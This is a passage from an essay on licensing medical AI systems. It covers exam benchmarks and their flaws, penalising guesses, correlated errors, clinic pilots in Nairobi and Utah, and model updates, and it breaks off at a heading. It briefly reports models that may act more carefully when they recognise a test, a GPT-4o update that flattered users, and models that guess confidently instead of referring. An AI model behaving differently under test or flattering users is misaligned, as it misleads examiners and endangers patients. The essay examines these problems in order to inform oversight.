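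Some of the drop comes from the questions. An exam question may ask for the best next step when three steps would be reasonable, and the candidate can tell which one the examiner wants only by seeing the choices. Physicians would also lose points on such a test, and the comparison includes none, so these results don't show that the models are worse than doctors at open questions. But in 2026 a multiple-choice score greatly overstated how often a model could produce the expected answer without seeing the choices.

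In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct choice in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right response to 68 of them. If the original answer was "Reassurance", for instance, a candidate now had to rule out every other treatment, though the medical reasoning was the same as before.

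All six models did worse. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.6 to 83.8 percent and Llama 3.3 70B from 80.9 to 42.6 percent. The two models trained to reason at length before answering lost the least, 9 and 16 points. Nearly all leading models now reason this way, so they would probably do better than the ones Bedi and colleagues tested, which came out in 2024 and early 2025. The test had only 68 questions, so the estimates are rough, and DeepSeek-R1's drop could plausibly have been anywhere from 3 to 19 points.

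Medical schools have a test called the script concordance test, which comes closer to bedside practice. *ER-Reason* (2025) explains that the candidate receives a case, a hypothesis and a new piece of information, and judges how the information should change her belief in the hypothesis. Suppose a woman is short of breath and her doctor suspects a blood clot in her lung. Learning that she got off a twelve-hour flight yesterday should make a clot seem more likely, but learning that she is left-handed should change nothing. Examiners score the answers by how closely they match those of a panel of experienced physicians.

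McCoy, the neurology resident who warned about the "fragile frontier", built a set of 750 such questions from ten sources and gave it to ten leading models. The best scored 67.8 percent, according to The Gateway, the University of Alberta's student newspaper. The models did about as well as first- or second-year medical students and worse than senior residents. They treated irrelevant details as important about 90 percent of the time. ICT&health's *AI falls short in clinical reasoning despite exam success* reports that some of the training meant to make models more helpful made them more overconfident.

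Other researchers reached more favorable conclusions with models of the same period. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarizes a paper in *Science* in which OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, outperformed physicians on published diagnostic puzzles and real emergency department cases. Different scoring may explain the results. A model does well on a diagnostic puzzle if its answer includes the right disease, regardless of its reasoning. On a script concordance test, it does well if it revises its judgment as much as the panel would, and it loses points whenever it disagrees with the panel, even if the panel is wrong.

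Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* supports this explanation. Researchers at the hospital system tested 21 models and found that they were getting better at naming the final diagnosis when they had all the information, but were still weak at listing the possibilities when some was missing. The models trained to reason did better than older ones, but epocrates calls the improvement incremental. The analysis ended in December 2025, and the leading models have improved a great deal since. A licensing office would have to test whether they have improved at this particular skill, because exam scores won't show it.

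### Leaked questions

A model may have seen the exam questions during training. MedQA and similar question collections have been on the internet for years, and developers train models on much of the internet. A model that had memorized the answers would get the same score as one that had worked them out.

Nananukul and Kejriwal looked for signs of memorization by showing each model only the answer options and asking it to write the question. Qwen 3.7 Plus wrote a question that matched the original in 26.8 percent of cases, and the weakest model did so in 9.3 percent. This is an imperfect test of memory, because a strong model might guess that a list of four heart drugs belongs with a question about heart failure. But in multiple choice, models scored 7.4 points higher on the questions they could reconstruct than on the others, and the gap was 14.5 points without the answer options.

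Memory can't explain most of the score, though. The models answered 56 to 71 percent of the questions correctly but could not reconstruct them, and this was the largest group of questions for every model. The Spanish result also suggests that memory isn't the main explanation, since GPT-5.2 could not have trained on an exam that had been public for two days. It could still have learned from earlier years' exams, as human candidates do.

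Companies' own announcements need more caution. OpenEvidence, which makes an AI assistant for physicians, advertised a score of 100 percent on the USMLE. The questions came from a sample exam that anyone can download, and the company left out those with images. In a 2026 comparison in *Nature Medicine*, OpenEvidence's product got 89.6 percent of licensing exam questions right, against 97.4 percent for Gemini, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. The tests used different questions, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but a clinic deciding what to buy would do better to rely on the *Nature Medicine* result.

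A licensing office could write new questions and keep them secret, as the USMLE does. But if it sent the questions to a model running on the developer's computers, the developer could record them and train the next version on them. To prevent this, the office would have to run the model on its own machines or retire every question after one use. It would also need to limit attempts, as state boards do for people, but a developer could still privately test hundreds of slightly different versions on similar questions and submit the one that happened to do best.

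### Knowing when to refer

The rural clinic's AI is supposed to refer anything serious or outside its scope to a human. The USMLE can't test whether it would, because the exam doesn't subtract points for wrong answers. A candidate who has no idea how to answer a four-option question has a one in four chance of getting it right by guessing and no chance if they leave it blank, so sensible candidates always guess.

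Suppose two models can each answer 270 of 300 exam questions without guessing. The first guesses on the other 30, gets about 7 right, and scores about 92 percent. The second declines to answer those 30 and scores 90 percent. The exam ranks the first model higher, but with patients it would give confident wrong advice about problems it can't solve, while the second would refer those patients to a doctor.

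Subtracting points for errors would fix this, if the penalty were large enough. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses *c* points, and referring the patient earns nothing. A model with probability *p* of being right scores *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average by answering, so it should answer only when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). Spain's exam deducts a third of a point for each error, which sets the threshold at 25 percent, just high enough that blind guessing among four options gains nothing on average. A penalty of one point would raise the threshold to 50 percent, and a penalty of nine points would raise it to 90. The penalty should depend on the harm an error could do, so a wrong answer about a rash could lose one point and a wrong answer about chest pain nine or more. A model that referred every patient would score zero and fail.

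The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis already deducts one point for each wrong answer in AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge in fields that include health and law. It also publishes how often each model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, as a share of the questions it doesn't answer correctly. In November 2026, it reported a rate of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting. In late October, the rates were 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

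These models would probably all pass a medical licensing exam, yet the worst of them guesses about fifteen times as often as the best when it doesn't know the answer. The number of wrong answers also depends on how much each model knows. A model that lacked the answer to 20 of 100 questions and guessed on 59 percent of those would give about 12 wrong answers. One that lacked 50 and guessed on 4 percent would give 2, but it would also send 48 patients to a doctor. A clinic with plenty of doctors would prefer the cautious model, but a clinic with no doctors might reasonably hesitate to use it.

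An office might ask the model to rate its confidence and refer patients when the rating is low. When Carpio Salmerón and colleagues asked models to rate their certainty from 1 to 100, the ratings were higher on average for right answers than for wrong ones. GPT-5.2 had the widest gap, but it made so few mistakes that its average for wrong answers is based on only a few questions. In an earlier test of other models, the gap was only 0.6 to 5.4 percentage points, too narrow to separate safe answers from dangerous ones.

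Some models can also tell a test from real use, and a question with four lettered options is easy to recognize as a test. If a model behaved more carefully in the exam than in the clinic, its exam results would mislead the examiners even if they had set the penalties correctly.

### One mistake, repeated

An average score does not show how a model's mistakes are distributed, and that distribution matters more for a model than for a physician. Suppose 10,000 patients with the same condition each see a different doctor. If each doctor has a 5 percent chance of missing the condition, and their mistakes are independent, about 500 patients will go undiagnosed, and the number will rarely be below 450 or above 550.

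Suppose instead that all 10,000 patients consult one model that missed 5 percent of the diagnoses on its exam. It might miss each condition one time in twenty, and then the result is the same as with the doctors. Or it might get the same exam score by always recognizing 95 conditions out of 100 and never recognizing the other five. In that case it will miss none of these patients if their condition is one of the 95, and all of them if it is one of the five.

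Most models are somewhere in between, since their answers vary with the wording of the question and with chance. The correlation between errors measures this. It is 0 if misdiagnosing one patient doesn't change the chance of misdiagnosing the next, and 1 if the model is either right about every patient or wrong about every patient. With 10,000 patients and a 5 percent miss rate, the standard deviation of the number missed is √(475 × (1 + 9,999 × correlation)). That is 22 patients if the errors are independent. With a correlation of only 0.1, it is about 690, so the clinic could easily miss well over a thousand people.

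Doctors' mistakes are not fully independent, because they read the same textbooks. Many have overlooked heart attacks in women whose symptoms differed from the textbook description. But a patient who doubts one doctor has a reasonable chance of getting a different answer from another, whereas asking the same model again is much less useful.

A second opinion from a different company's model helps less than one might expect. In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, models from different families gave the same wrong answers to the hardest questions, and they may have learned the same mistakes from the same texts. Nananukul and Kejriwal had twelve models vote on each question, and the majority was right 88.0 percent of the time, compared with 88.3 percent for the best single model. The best committee of four, which they picked after seeing the results, reached only 89.4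 percent.

Some of these shared errors are probably mistakes in the answer key. All twelve models missed the same 107 of the 3,076 questions, and when strong models agree on an answer that differs from the official one, the official answer is sometimes wrong. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) compared two published sets of answers to the Spanish exam and found that they conflicted on 43 of 773 questions, most of them from the 2017 exam. When four models all agreed on an answer, it matched the key on only 36 percent of the 2017 questions, compared with at least 85 percent in every other year, so the researchers dropped 2017. Once models get nearly everything right, an examiner has to check the answer key before counting a disagreement as a model's error.

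Errors that repeat are easier to find and correct. If a model misses the same condition in every patient, an examiner who tests that condition a few dozen times will notice, and the developer can correct the error everywhere. An exam with one or two questions on each condition will usually not reveal the error.

### A better exam

An exam designed for models could include thousands of questions. If a model diagnosed a condition correctly in 59 varied cases out of 59, an examiner could be 95 percent confident that it missed fewer than 5 percent of such cases, because a model that missed 5 percent or more would get all 59 right less than one time in twenty. Testing 200 conditions this way would take 11,800 cases, far more than any physician could sit through. At the prices Nananukul and Kejriwal paid to test GPT-5.6 Luna, running the cases would cost about $34. Writing them would cost much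 more, because physicians would have to check that the cases varied as real patients do and that the answers were right.

The cases should be new, and most should have no answer options. Some should leave out information the model needs, such as a potassium result, to test whether it asks for it. The examiner could add an irrelevant detail to some cases and check that the answer stays the same, then change an important detail and check that the answer changes. Scoring should give credit for appropriate referrals and deduct more for dangerous errors than for minor ones.

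Some cases should also include a wrong suggestion from a colleague. When researchers gave eight models 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the models often changed their lists of possible diagnoses to match a clinician's. Their lists shared at least three diagnoses with the clinician's in 65.8 percent of simulations before they saw the clinician's reasoning and in 93.5 percent afterward. This is useful if the clinician is right, but in the rural clinic the AI might be the only check on a tired nurse's first guess, and it would need to keep its own answer when the evidence supported it.

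Even when every strong model answers a question correctly, examiners could learn something from how each model reached its answer. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests this approach on general benchmarks, using records of correct answers to estimate a model's capability. A licensing office could use it to find models that recommend the right drug for a bad reason, though a model's written reasoning does not always accurately describe how it reached the answer.

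The exam should test the whole deployed system several times. Settings alone can change the result. GPT-5.2 got 199 questions right on the Spanish exam when the researchers gave it only the question, and 197 when they first told it that it was an experienced specialist. Even the best exam could not replace supervised practice, because it would use written cases, whereas patients who describe their own symptoms leave things out.

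A board exam is still useful as a minimum standard, though Bressman may be right that passing one is no longer a meaningful benchmark for the leading models. An examiner learns more from a failure than from a pass. A model that gets a third of the questions wrong on a standard exam should not treat patients alone, whatever its other strengths, and some models now on offer do that badly. The exam also costs little to give, and it lets a state compare products whose makers would each rather report results from their own test.

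A minimum exam score would especially improve the Cicero Institute's bill, which automatically gives companies a provisional license when the state misses its deadline. If the law first required every applicant to pass an independent exam on unseen questions, the state could run it in a few days and at least reject the worst systems before the deadline.

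## What supervised practice has shown so far

No AI system has completed the supervised "residency" that Bressman and colleagues propose. But researchers have tested models with members of the public and in working clinics, and in 2026 Utah began letting AI systems handle prescriptions under review. This work has exposed problems that exam scores did not predict. Most of it has been too small to show that a system could safely work alone.

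### When patients describe their own symptoms

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios and asked what they would do. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the best response to each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

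When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time and chose the best response 56.3 percent of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5 percent of the time and chose the best response less than 44.2 percent of the time. People without a model chose responses about as well as those using one, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

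In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 percent of conversations, partly because people left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. People also had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation, a third of which were correct, and the conditions people listed at the end were only slightly more accurate. Two people described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

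Exam questions did not predict these failures. The researchers gave the models 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80 percent while people using it scored below 20 percent. They also had another AI play the patient, which would be a cheap way for a licensing office to test conversation. The simulated patients did better than real people, and their results were only weakly related to those of real people.

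Sumant Ranji, the physician who criticized Emanuel's article, concluded in UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that patients should not yet use public chatbots for diagnosis or triage. This is a fair reading of the evidence, but the models in the study date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants were also acting, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully or be too frightened to describe it well.

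The AI in Bergman's rural clinic would avoid part of the problem, because it would decide whether to refer a patient instead of leaving her to choose among its suggestions. It would still depend on what she told it. A supervised period would test that, as long as the patients were real and the reviewers read the conversations as well as the AI's summaries.

### An AI that checks clinicians in Nairobi

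The largest trials in working clinics took place at Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship, see most of the patients. A tool called AI Consult, built on GPT-4o, reviewed the clinicians' work by reading each patient's record as they typed. It showed a green mark if it found no problem, a yellow one for a moderate concern, and a red alert that the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing.

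*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision-support tool. Physicians who did not know which visits had involved AI rated a random sample of 5,666. Clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors, or about one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, paid for the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians who rated the visits.

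A later trial was a stricter test because it measured what happened to patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Their June 2026 paper, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, reports that treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0 percent of the others.

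After the researchers adjusted for differences among clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool, but the result was also compatible with a 45 percent reduction or an 8 percent increase. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, probably because the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other.

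The trial found no sign that the tool harmed anyone. Clinicians using it wrote better notes, and experts were more likely to judge their recorded diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate. Better notes may not mean better care, since the experts saw only what the clinicians had written down. The tool may still have helped patients in ways the trial could not detect, because few treatments failed in either group. According to epocrates, a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest improvement.

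Some benefits would also take longer than 14 days to appear. Michigan Public (2026) described a clinical officer named Njeri who heard a suspicious heart sound in an infant. She credited AI Consult, which double-checks her work, with helping her catch it, and said the child would otherwise have gone home. A specialist confirmed a heart defect that may need surgery.

These results provide little evidence about whether GPT-4o could have run the clinics alone, but Penda's method would suit a licensing trial. In the 2025 study, Penda ran AI Consult in "shadow mode" for the clinicians who weren't given the tool, recording the alerts it would have given without showing them. An AI being considered for a license could likewise make a decision in each case without anyone acting on it. Reviewers could then compare its decisions with what the clinicians did, and its mistakes would put no patient at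 risk.

In a study published in 2026 by Google and researchers at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, Google's conversational AI, AMIE, interviewed 100 patients by text before their primary care appointments. A physician watched each conversation and could stop it for safety reasons, but never had to. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90 percent of cases. Reviewers rated its diagnoses about as highly as the physicians', but found the physicians' treatment plans more practical and cost-effective. The study had no comparison group, and every patient went on to see a doctor.

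### Doctronic's prescription renewals in Utah

A Utah pilot comes closer than any of these studies to the supervised stage of a license. The state began it in January 2026 with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for $4 each. Under the state's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), Utah agreed not to treat these renewals as unlicensed practice for 12 months. It also agreed not to discipline the physicians whose names appear on the prescriptions merely for relying on the AI. Either party can end the agreement at any time.

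In Utah's pilot program, Doctronic's AI may renew a prescription a clinician has already written, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances. The program covers 191 drugs, including psychiatric medications and birth control, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, considers most of the drugs low risk but warns that AI's role could quickly grow beyond what the state intended, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*.

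A patient first proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The AI checks the prescription against a national pharmacy database and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in her health. It then sends the renewal to her pharmacy or refers her to a physician.

The company's application cited a study rather than an exam. In 500 telehealth urgent-care visits, Doctronic's AI chose the same main diagnosis as the clinician 81 percent of the time and a matching treatment plan 99.2 percent of the time. The company's founders co-wrote the study. Diagnosing a new illness is also a different task from deciding whether an old prescription is still safe.

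The pilot has three phases. Physicians first approve every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, then review renewals soon after the AI issues them, and finally check a random sample. Accounts differ on how many cases the phases cover. The company's proposal refers to the first 250 patients, whereas JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* describes the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) also counts by group of medicines and puts the second phase at 1,000 requests.

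Counting by class makes more sense, because 250 clean renewals of blood pressure drugs are weak evidence about antidepressants. But it would make the first phase much longer. If the 191 drugs fell into ten classes, physicians would have to approve 2,500 renewals in advance.

#### The medical board's objection

Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board signed the letter on April 20 asking for the suspension of the state's AI prescription program. The board warned that patients who keep renewing prescriptions without an assessment could stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years. At a March meeting, its chair, Alan Smith, had said he feared that "nothing's going to happen until we have some deaths", according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026).

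The state replied the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Officials refused to suspend the pilot because a physician was still reviewing every renewal, which in their view kept it at the standard of care. They added that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before the pilot began, and invited the board to examine the data.

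The state had a good answer to the immediate worry about safety, but the board also objected to a later stage, when the AI would issue renewals before anyone checked them. Whether the pilot should reach that stage depends on the quality of its data. Daniel Aaron, who teaches law at the University of Utah and has a medical degree, told KUER that he saw flaws in how Doctronic collects data and wanted the state to suspend and redesign the program.

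#### What the figures show

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. When the AI and a clinician disagreed, Doctronic's analyses rated the risk to the patient as minor to moderate at worst. The state said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it planned to measure most outcomes in later phases.

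According to Nonalgorithmic, data that journalists obtained from the state in October show that patients made 2,317 requests between January and September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. The published account does not explain what happened to the rest. The AI may have referred them to physicians, or patients may have given up. The safety record therefore covers only about a quarter of the requests, probably the simplest ones.

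Doctronic says its AI agreed with human doctors 97 percent of the time and caused no adverse events. The agreement rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many requests should be refused. If careful physicians would approve 97 of every 100 requests, a program that approved everything would also agree with them 97 percent of the time, while approving all three requests that should have been refused. The state was right to require Doctronic to report agreement on approvals and refusals separately, because the refusal figure matters more and the overall rate doesn't show it.

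In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, two physicians disagreed with the AI and flagged a safety concern. That is about 0.6 percent if physicians reviewed all 2,317 requests, and over 2 percent if they reviewed only those the AI completed. Ten volunteer clinicians are now checking the company's results for the state.

The AI may also lack information that a physician would have. Researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, found nothing in the public materials showing that it can see laboratory results or physicians' notes. Under Doctronic's proposal, it asks patients whether they have had the recommended tests. A woman taking lisinopril could truthfully say yes without knowing that her potassium was too high. A reviewing physician who saw only her answers would also approve the renewal, and the case would count as agreement with the AI.

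Tanner reported that a practitioner was still authorizing every request in early November, ten months into a 12-month agreement. This could mean that the state is being properly cautious, or only that the requests are spread thinly across many drugs.

Utah set a stricter standard for Legion Health, whose AI renews some psychiatric drugs. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with more than 98 percent of the AI's first 250 decisions and more than 99 percent of the next 1,000. Doctronic's 97 percent would not meet this standard, though the two companies may measure agreement differently. The standard is still imprecise. It allows up to four disagreements in the first 250 cases, so an AI with a true agreement rate of 97 percent would pass that stage by luck about 13 percent of the time, and one with a true rate of 99 percent would fail it about 11 percent of the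 time.

### Acne prescriptions and the rule of three

In October, Utah approved a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes new treatments for acne. According to TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026), the pilot will last one year and cover only mild and moderate cases. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical drugs. Becker's Hospital Review reported that a physician will approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions after the fact for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample.

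The reasoning used for 59 correct diagnoses in a row also applies to these pilots. If an AI makes a serious error in a fraction *p* of cases, the chance that it makes none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives the highest plausible error rate. When that rate is small, it is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Cases with no serious error | Highest plausible error rate | When a pilot reaches this number |
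|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | Nolla, end of approval in advance |
| 250 | 1.2% | Legion, end of approval in advance |
| 500 | 0.6% | Nolla, end of review of every case |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | Legion, end of its second stage |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | None of them |

After 100 flawless prescriptions, Nolla's AI could still be making a serious error in up to one case in 33. Its true rate might be far lower, but 100 cases are too few to show it. A single serious error would raise the upper limit on the error rate for *n* cases from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 would take about 47,000 cases instead of 30,000.

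These numbers may be good enough for acne, where most mistakes would mean irritated skin or a few wasted weeks. A rare but serious mistake might be taking a skin cancer for a stubborn pimple. A group of 500 young patients with acne may not include a single such case, in which case a clean record would not show whether the AI can recognize one.

After the 500th patient, safety would depend mainly on the weekly sample. If the AI wrote 200 prescriptions a week and averaged one serious error among them, a physician who checked 20 would come across a serious error only about once every ten weeks. Sampling works better if the physician chooses the riskiest cases, such as patients who reported a changing spot, and adds a few random ones to catch unexpected errors.

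Doctronic's AI completed fewer than 600 renewals in nine months. At that pace, 30,000 clean cases would take more than 37 years. Penda's clinics record over 1,000 visits a day, so they could run an AI in shadow mode on 30,000 cases in about a month. Judging the results would take longer. At five minutes a case, it would take one physician 2,500 hours, which is more than a year's work. That would be a modest amount of work for a product that might treat millions of people, and several states could share it by pooling their cases.

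Few residents treat 30,000 patients before they get a license, so a state that required this of an AI would hold it to a higher standard than a physician. One reason to do so is that a physician who makes a serious error once in 1,000 cases might harm a few patients a year, while an AI with the same error rate would harm 1,000 in a million renewals. But the state could raise the number of patients in steps as the evidence grew, so that an AI with only 500 reviewed cases was not treating half a million people.

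### Judging finished work in other fields

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures something similar to supervised practice for freelance work. They gave AI agents real projects that clients had paid people to do, in fields such as architecture, product design and data analysis, and evaluators judged whether each result was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

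The index distinguishes between models that would score about the same on an exam. The best model scored about twice as high as its closest competitors but still fell short of the professional on most of these projects. A licensing office could learn more from reviewing a hundred finished tasks than from adding a thousand exam questions.

Evidence from supervised practice goes out of date quickly. The best score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, about as long as Doctronic's pilot, so a much better AI may be available by the time a state finishes studying one.

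The index provides little information about safety, though. The percentage of good results matters most for work like floor plans, because a client can reject a bad one before anyone builds from it. But a patient may take the wrong pill before anyone notices, so a licensing board would also need to know how bad the failures are.

### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

All these pilots rely on the reviewing physician to notice when the AI is wrong. People are poor at this kind of checking. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues had radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The most experienced readers were right 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 45 percent of the time when it was wrong.

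Rare mistakes are especially easy to miss. In an experiment that Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005, volunteers searched cluttered images for a tool. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one and 30 percent when only one in a hundred did. As an AI improves, its errors become rarer and its reviewers will probably miss a larger share of them.

This also weakens the statistics. If reviewers catch only half of the serious errors, the rule of three becomes a rule of six, and a serious error rate of 6 percent remains plausible even after they find none in 100 cases. Doctronic's first reviewers also work for Doctronic, which wants the pilot to succeed, whereas a medical resident's supervisors seldom have a financial stake in whether she passes.

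Reviewers can also err by ignoring good advice. In the Nairobi trial, an expert panel examined 1,000 of AI Consult's red alerts and judged 92 percent safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20 percent of cases and not at all in 23 percent, and the panel thought 72 percent of their decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. During the 2025 rollout, clinicians at first ignored so many alerts that Penda began coaching them and showing them how they compared with colleagues. Agreement with reviewers in Utah is therefore an imperfect measure of the AI's accuracy.

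A state could measure how well its reviewers work. Airport security systems insert images of fake weapons into luggage scans to keep screeners alert and record how many they find. Utah could slip a few deliberately wrong renewals into each reviewer's queue and cancel them before they reached a pharmacy. It could also have some physicians decide before seeing the AI's answer, so that they wouldn't be tempted to agree with it. Independent evaluators would help as well. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reported that the Doctronic pilot began with no plans for an independent evaluation. The October pilots do include independent evaluations, according to Stevens (2026) in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*.

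Supporters of the pilots can reply, much as the Cicero Institute does, that the alternative is AI with no review. One in six American adults asks a chatbot about health at least once a month, according to surveys that Bean and colleagues cite. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that not taking prescribed medicine causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States. If easier renewals prevented even a small part of those deaths, the benefit could outweigh the harm from a fair number of mistakes.

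This is a good argument for running the pilots, but a weak one for relaxing the review. Nobody has yet shown that Doctronic's patients take their medicine more regularly. Whether the AI makes patients safer also depends on what they would have done without it. Someone whose blood pressure prescription has run out and who cannot get an appointment for two months is probably safer with the AI and an inattentive reviewer than without the pills. Someone whose own doctor would have checked last week's blood test before renewing the prescription may be worse off with the AI. Utah could find out how many of Doctronic's patients belong to each group by asking them, when they request a renewal, what they would otherwise have done.

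## What happens to a license when the model changes

Exams and supervised trials only provide evidence about the version of a system that was tested. A company can replace the model behind a medical service overnight, and the service may look the same to patients. A licensing office therefore has to decide which changes require new evidence.

### What can change

Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, describes a deployment as the combination of a model, its data, the actions it can take, the people who oversee it, the controls that can stop it, and what it is used for. A change to any of these can alter how the system treats patients, even if its name stays the same.

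Developers may keep a model's name after changing its weights through further training. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after its launch in May 2024. The update of April 25, 2025 made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. People posted conversations in which it praised terrible ideas, including a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on April 28.

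In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had begun training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the part of the training that had limited flattery. The model did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. The updated model would probably also have passed a licensing exam made up of knowledge questions.

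A change to a model's instructions can matter as much as a change to its weights. In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI apologized after its chatbot Grok praised Hitler in posts on X. xAI said that the underlying model was not the cause and blamed a change, live for 16 hours, to the code that fed the bot its instructions.

Tools also affect performance. When Eulerich and colleagues tested models on accounting exams, giving them a calculator and other resources raised the average score by about 9 points. A service that lost these tools could presumably score that much lower.

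Data sources can change without anyone modifying the AI. If a clinic switched laboratories, a system that renews lisinopril might stop receiving potassium results. The patients can change as well. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital turned off its sepsis-warning program, the Epic model mentioned earlier, because the pandemic had changed its mix of patients and the program was raising too many false alarms.

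Safeguards are often separate programs that screen what goes into a model and what comes out. In February 2025 Anthropic reported that adding such filters to one of its models cut the success rate of attempts to extract dangerous weapons information from 86 to 4.4 percent. An exam taken with the filters on would show little about how the model behaves without them.

Many services also route each question to one of several models. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, the software that chose between a fast model and a slower, more capable one failed for part of a day. The chief executive, Sam Altman, said this made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". The same month, a routing error at Anthropic sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a different purpose, affecting 16 percent of those requests in the worst hour. Anthropic's evaluations missed the drop in quality that users were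 reporting.

Finally, a developer can retire a model. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-4.5 to other companies in February 2025 and withdrew it from them that July. A service licensed on that version would have had less than five months to use it.

### Whether newer versions do better work

Newer versions are usually much better at professional tasks. HealthBench, a 2025 OpenAI test, grades responses to 5,000 health conversations against criteria written by physicians. One version of GPT-4o scored 32 percent, and o3, released about eight months later, scored 60 percent. GDPval compares models' finished work with that of experienced professionals in 44 occupations. GPT-5 matched or beat the professional in 38.8 percent of comparisons in 2025, GPT-5.2 in 70.9 percent that December, and GPT-5.4 in 83 percent in March 2026.

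A better model can still be worse at something that matters to a licensing office. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that o3 made more claims overall than its predecessor, o1, both true and false. It answered more questions about public figures correctly, but it also gave false answers 33 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for o1. That would be a serious step backward for the AI in the rural clinic, which must refer patients when it is unsure.

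A model's scores can also fall while its name stays the same. Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and found that accuracy on USMLE questions fell from about 87 to 82 percent. Accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84 to 51 percent, partly because the June version was less likely to follow an instruction to work through the problem in steps.

### Releases in 2026 and a two-year license

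OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, then GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 by November 2026. At that pace, a company that started the Cicero Institute's two-year provisional period with OpenAI's newest model would see about nine newer ones released before it could ordinarily apply for a full license.

The blood pressure company in the earlier example would have had the same problem while it waited for the state's decision. If it had applied in March 2026 with a service built on GPT-5.2, OpenAI would have released a better model within the month. The company would then have had to choose between opening with an outdated model and asking the state to judge a system that its application had not described.

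### Four rules for handling updates

#### Freeze the version

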